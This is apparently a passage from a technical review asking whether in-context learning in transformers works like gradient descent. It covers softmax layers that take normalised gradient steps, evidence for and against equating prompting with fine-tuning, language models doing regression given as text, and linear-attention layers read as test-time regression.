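Softmax can help with classification. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that one softmax layer can take an exact gradient step. Each label y_j is 1 or −1, depending on which side of an unknown plane the input x_j lies. The prompt contains a token (z_j, 0) for each example, where z_j = y_j x_j. One more token, (0, θ), holds the current estimate of the weight vector, θ, which classifies example j correctly if θ^T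 z_j is positive.

The loss is (1/n) Σ_j exp(−θ^T z_j). Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives −Σ_j s_j z_j, with

s_j = exp(−θ^T z_j) / Σ_k exp(−θ^T z_k).

These are the softmax weights for the scores −θ^T z_j. The layer therefore needs −I in the block of Q that pairs an example with the estimate, and α times the identity in the block of P that writes from the example slot to the estimate slot. It then makes the update

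θ ← θ + α Σ_j s_j z_j,

which is a step of normalised gradient descent. These are the same two blocks that Huang and colleagues used for regression with a weight slot. Two other blocks of Q can contain anything, because they add the same number to the scores of all examples and the softmax cancels it.

For example, let z_1 = (2, 0), z_2 = (0, 1) and θ = (1, 0). The scores are −2 and 0, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and a step with α = 1 gives θ = (1.24, 0.88). The step is mostly in the direction of the second example, which was on the boundary. Further steps turn θ towards the direction (1, 2), which puts the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. Zhang and Cao show that the error in θ's direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, while the known rate for plain gradient descent is only about log log L / log L.

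They also study training a single layer, with all weights starting at zero, to imitate one step of plain gradient descent from a random θ of length 1. For Gaussian inputs with variance σ² and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², they prove that only the two blocks above become nonzero. The block of P approaches η exp(σ²/2) times the identity, where η is the learning rate of the imitated step, and the block of Q approaches −I. The trained layer therefore takes a normalised step instead of the plain one it was trained to imitate.

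The architecture explains much of this result, which Zhang and Cao see as evidence that transformers can discover algorithms different from the ones they imitate. Softmax weights always add to one, so a layer of this form can't take a plain gradient step. And exp(σ²/2) is roughly the loss at a random starting θ, so the learned factor cancels the normalisation on typical training prompts. The two algorithms behave differently only over repeated steps, because plain gradient descent slows as the loss falls.

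When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly to prompts with 500 examples, its estimates stayed close to those of normalised gradient descent and were better than those of plain gradient descent. This also held for Laplace and uniform inputs with random covariances. They also trained looped models of 5, 10 and 20 layers to output the true weight vector, without a gradient teacher. The 20-layer model developed the same blocks, which is better evidence that the model discovered the algorithm itself. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, however.

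The exact match depends on the exponential loss, which the paper treats as a form of logistic regression by convention. With the usual logistic loss, example j would have the weight 1/(1 + exp(θ^T z_j)), which a softmax doesn't produce. The theory also assumes noiseless labels and a network without perceptrons or normalisation. For regression, trained softmax models come close to least squares, but researchers still dispute whether they do this with something like Newton's iteration.

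### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

For language models, "in-context learning is gradient descent" can mean that examples in the prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning the model's own weights on them, which is what Dai and colleagues argued. It can also mean that the activations contain a small model, like the estimate w in regression, which the layers improve step by step. Experiments on linear transformers support only the second claim.

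Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison by Dai and colleagues with the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter language models. For each attention layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the change in output caused by examples in the prompt and the change caused by fine-tuning. They did the same with untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity was 0.09 for both trained and untrained models. A similar measure for changes in attention scores gave 0.22 for trained models and 0.15 for untrained ones, so training may account for a small part of that similarity.

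They also found a flaw in the original measure, which scaled the outputs to length 1 before subtracting them. Suppose the prompt and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors to the same original output z, each with three times the squared length of z. After scaling, the two changes still have a cosine similarity of 1/4, because both contain the same multiple of −z.

Prompting also differs from fine-tuning in how information flows between layers. With a prompt, the change in a layer's output depends only on earlier layers, while in fine-tuning the gradient for that layer's weights also depends on later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. This raised the average cosine similarity for attention outputs across six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. This difference doesn't affect the linear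 regression results, where the gradient is that of a single linear model represented in the activations.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested both claims on the language model LLaMA-7B. They gave the model one to eight examples from text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, which is where von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores its starting weights.

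The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples also reached only 42% accuracy on a news classification task, and needed 512 examples to reach 69%. This is strong evidence against the fine-tuning claim for this model. It is weaker evidence against a small internal model, because such a model might not match any single value matrix, and its loss might not be the language-modelling loss that the researchers used. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible parts of the network, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

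They also object that real weights don't look like the construction. If an input and its label each occupied 4,096 coordinates, more than 99.99% of the entries of W_K and W_Q would have to be zero. LLaMA's matrices are much denser, and even the weight-sparse language models described earlier aren't that sparse. But a change of basis can make those zero entries nonzero, as explained earlier, so this objection rules out only the construction as written.

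The order of the examples provides a better objection. Gradient descent on all examples at once gives the same result in any order, while LLaMA's predictions changed with the order, and by more than those of a model fine-tuned on one example at a time. This excludes an exact match with ordinary gradient descent. However, gradient steps in stacked layers also depend on the order if the network has a causal mask, because the first layer then corrects each label using only the examples up to that point. For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 4), two linear layers with a step size of 0.1 on the summed errors estimate w as 1.73 in this order and 1.77 in the reverse order. Two ordinary gradient steps would give 1.65 in either order. Order sensitivity alone therefore can't exclude gradient steps inside a language model, though nobody has shown that this effect is large enough to explain LLaMA's behaviour.

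More recent work looks for other gradient methods. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, they find that attention to an answer correlates strongly with its score and that outputs shift towards high-scoring answers. A model could show both effects by copying from good examples, so these results don't establish that the models implement a policy gradient.

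### Regression problems written as text

Giving a language model the standard test task would be a more direct comparison. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) shows that models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 can do linear regression without further training when given pairs of inputs and outputs as text. On a dataset where only one of three input variables mattered, Claude 3 ranked third among 31 methods, slightly behind two versions of linear regression and ahead of random forests and gradient boosting. Many algorithms could produce such accurate predictions, so we can't tell from the ranking which one the model uses.

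In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) gave TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open language model, random linear tasks and planned to compare its mean squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and of GD++. They also included sine waves to see how the model behaves on nonlinear data. But the paper reports no errors for TinyLlama or either algorithm, so the test doesn't support or contradict the gradient interpretation. Its published results for full language models are the accuracies of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini in classifying points from two clusters.

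Even with published errors, this design could show little. It compares only average errors, and one small model may do badly simply because it handles decimal numbers poorly as text. A stronger test would compare the model's implied w with each candidate's, as Akyürek and colleagues did for their own models.

### Large models with linear attention

Some large models use linear or recurrent attention by design, usually to process long sequences more cheaply. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive many of these layers from one problem. A layer receives pairs of keys k_j and values v_j and has to find a function m that returns each value when given its key. It does this by reducing the loss

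½ Σ_j γ_j ‖v_j − m(k_j)‖²,

where the numbers γ_j set the importance of each pair. Different architectures correspond to different weights γ_j, different kinds of function m and different ways to minimise the loss.

If m is linear and all pairs count equally, the mesa-layer behind MesaNet computes the exact solution, apart from its penalty r. Leaving out the matrix inverse gives linear attention. Wang and colleagues therefore describe linear attention as least squares that ignores how the key coordinates vary together. Linear attention recalls values perfectly if the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal. If the keys aren't orthogonal, the memories interfere. For example, suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the values 1 and 0. Given the second key, linear attention returns 0.6, while least squares returns the correct value, 0.

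Text changes over time, so many newer layers count recent pairs more. With weights that shrink by a factor γ_t at each step, and again without the inverse, the stored matrix becomes

M_t = γ_t M_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T.

RetNet, RWKV-6 and Mamba-2 all use forms of this update. With γ_t = 0.9, a pair keeps about 35% of its weight after 10 more tokens.

This description holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show what a trained model has learned. The trained key and value matrices determine what the layer stores. In the one-layer regression models, the keys contained inputs and the values contained labels, which is why the layer's update was a gradient step on the task. In a language model, the keys might encode a word's position or grammatical role, and the layer would still be performing regression from keys to values. An analyst has to examine the weights to find out what the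 keys and values encode, and the gates make this harder because they change how much each key-value pair contributes from prompt to prompt.

Researchers know much less about trained models of this kind than about transformers. Barez and colleagues list basic open questions about Mamba and RWKV, including how their recurrent states store and update information and how to trace causal effects from one state to the next. Some tools, such as steering vectors and the tuned lens, work on these models with varying success, but they examine or change activations and don't extract an update rule from the weights.

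### Useful hypotheses or misleading models?

Toy models are useful because they suggest what to measure in larger ones. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solve the training equations of a one-layer linear transformer under simplifying assumptions. The model learns each input direction at a rate proportional to the square of its variance, so it learns a direction with variance 4 about 16 times as fast as one with variance 1. From this they derive measures that also apply to softmax models. One is the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

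In attention-only softmax models with two to four layers, curves based on this measure dipped around when in-context learning appeared. The one-layer model, which fails at the task, showed no such pattern. In another model, trained on modular arithmetic, the directions used by the value-projection product settled only when the test error dropped, long after the model had fitted its training data. Mainali and Teixeira call these parallels qualitative. Other kinds of staged learning could also produce them, and they show when a model learns something but not which algorithm it learns.

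The opposing view is that a simplified model can have an algorithm that the original lacks. Barez and colleagues raise this concern about the sparse networks that researchers fit to a language model's activations to make the model easier to interpret. Such a network can reproduce the outputs by different internal steps, so whether or not researchers find a mechanism in it, they need further tests to establish whether the language model has that mechanism. The concern is greater for linear transformers, which researchers train separately on other data and never fit to a language model.

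A toy model's predictions are also only as reliable as its simplifications. For example, whether a linear transformer predicts order sensitivity depends on the causal mask. For this reason, Shen and colleagues urge researchers to keep simplified experiments close to real language-model training.
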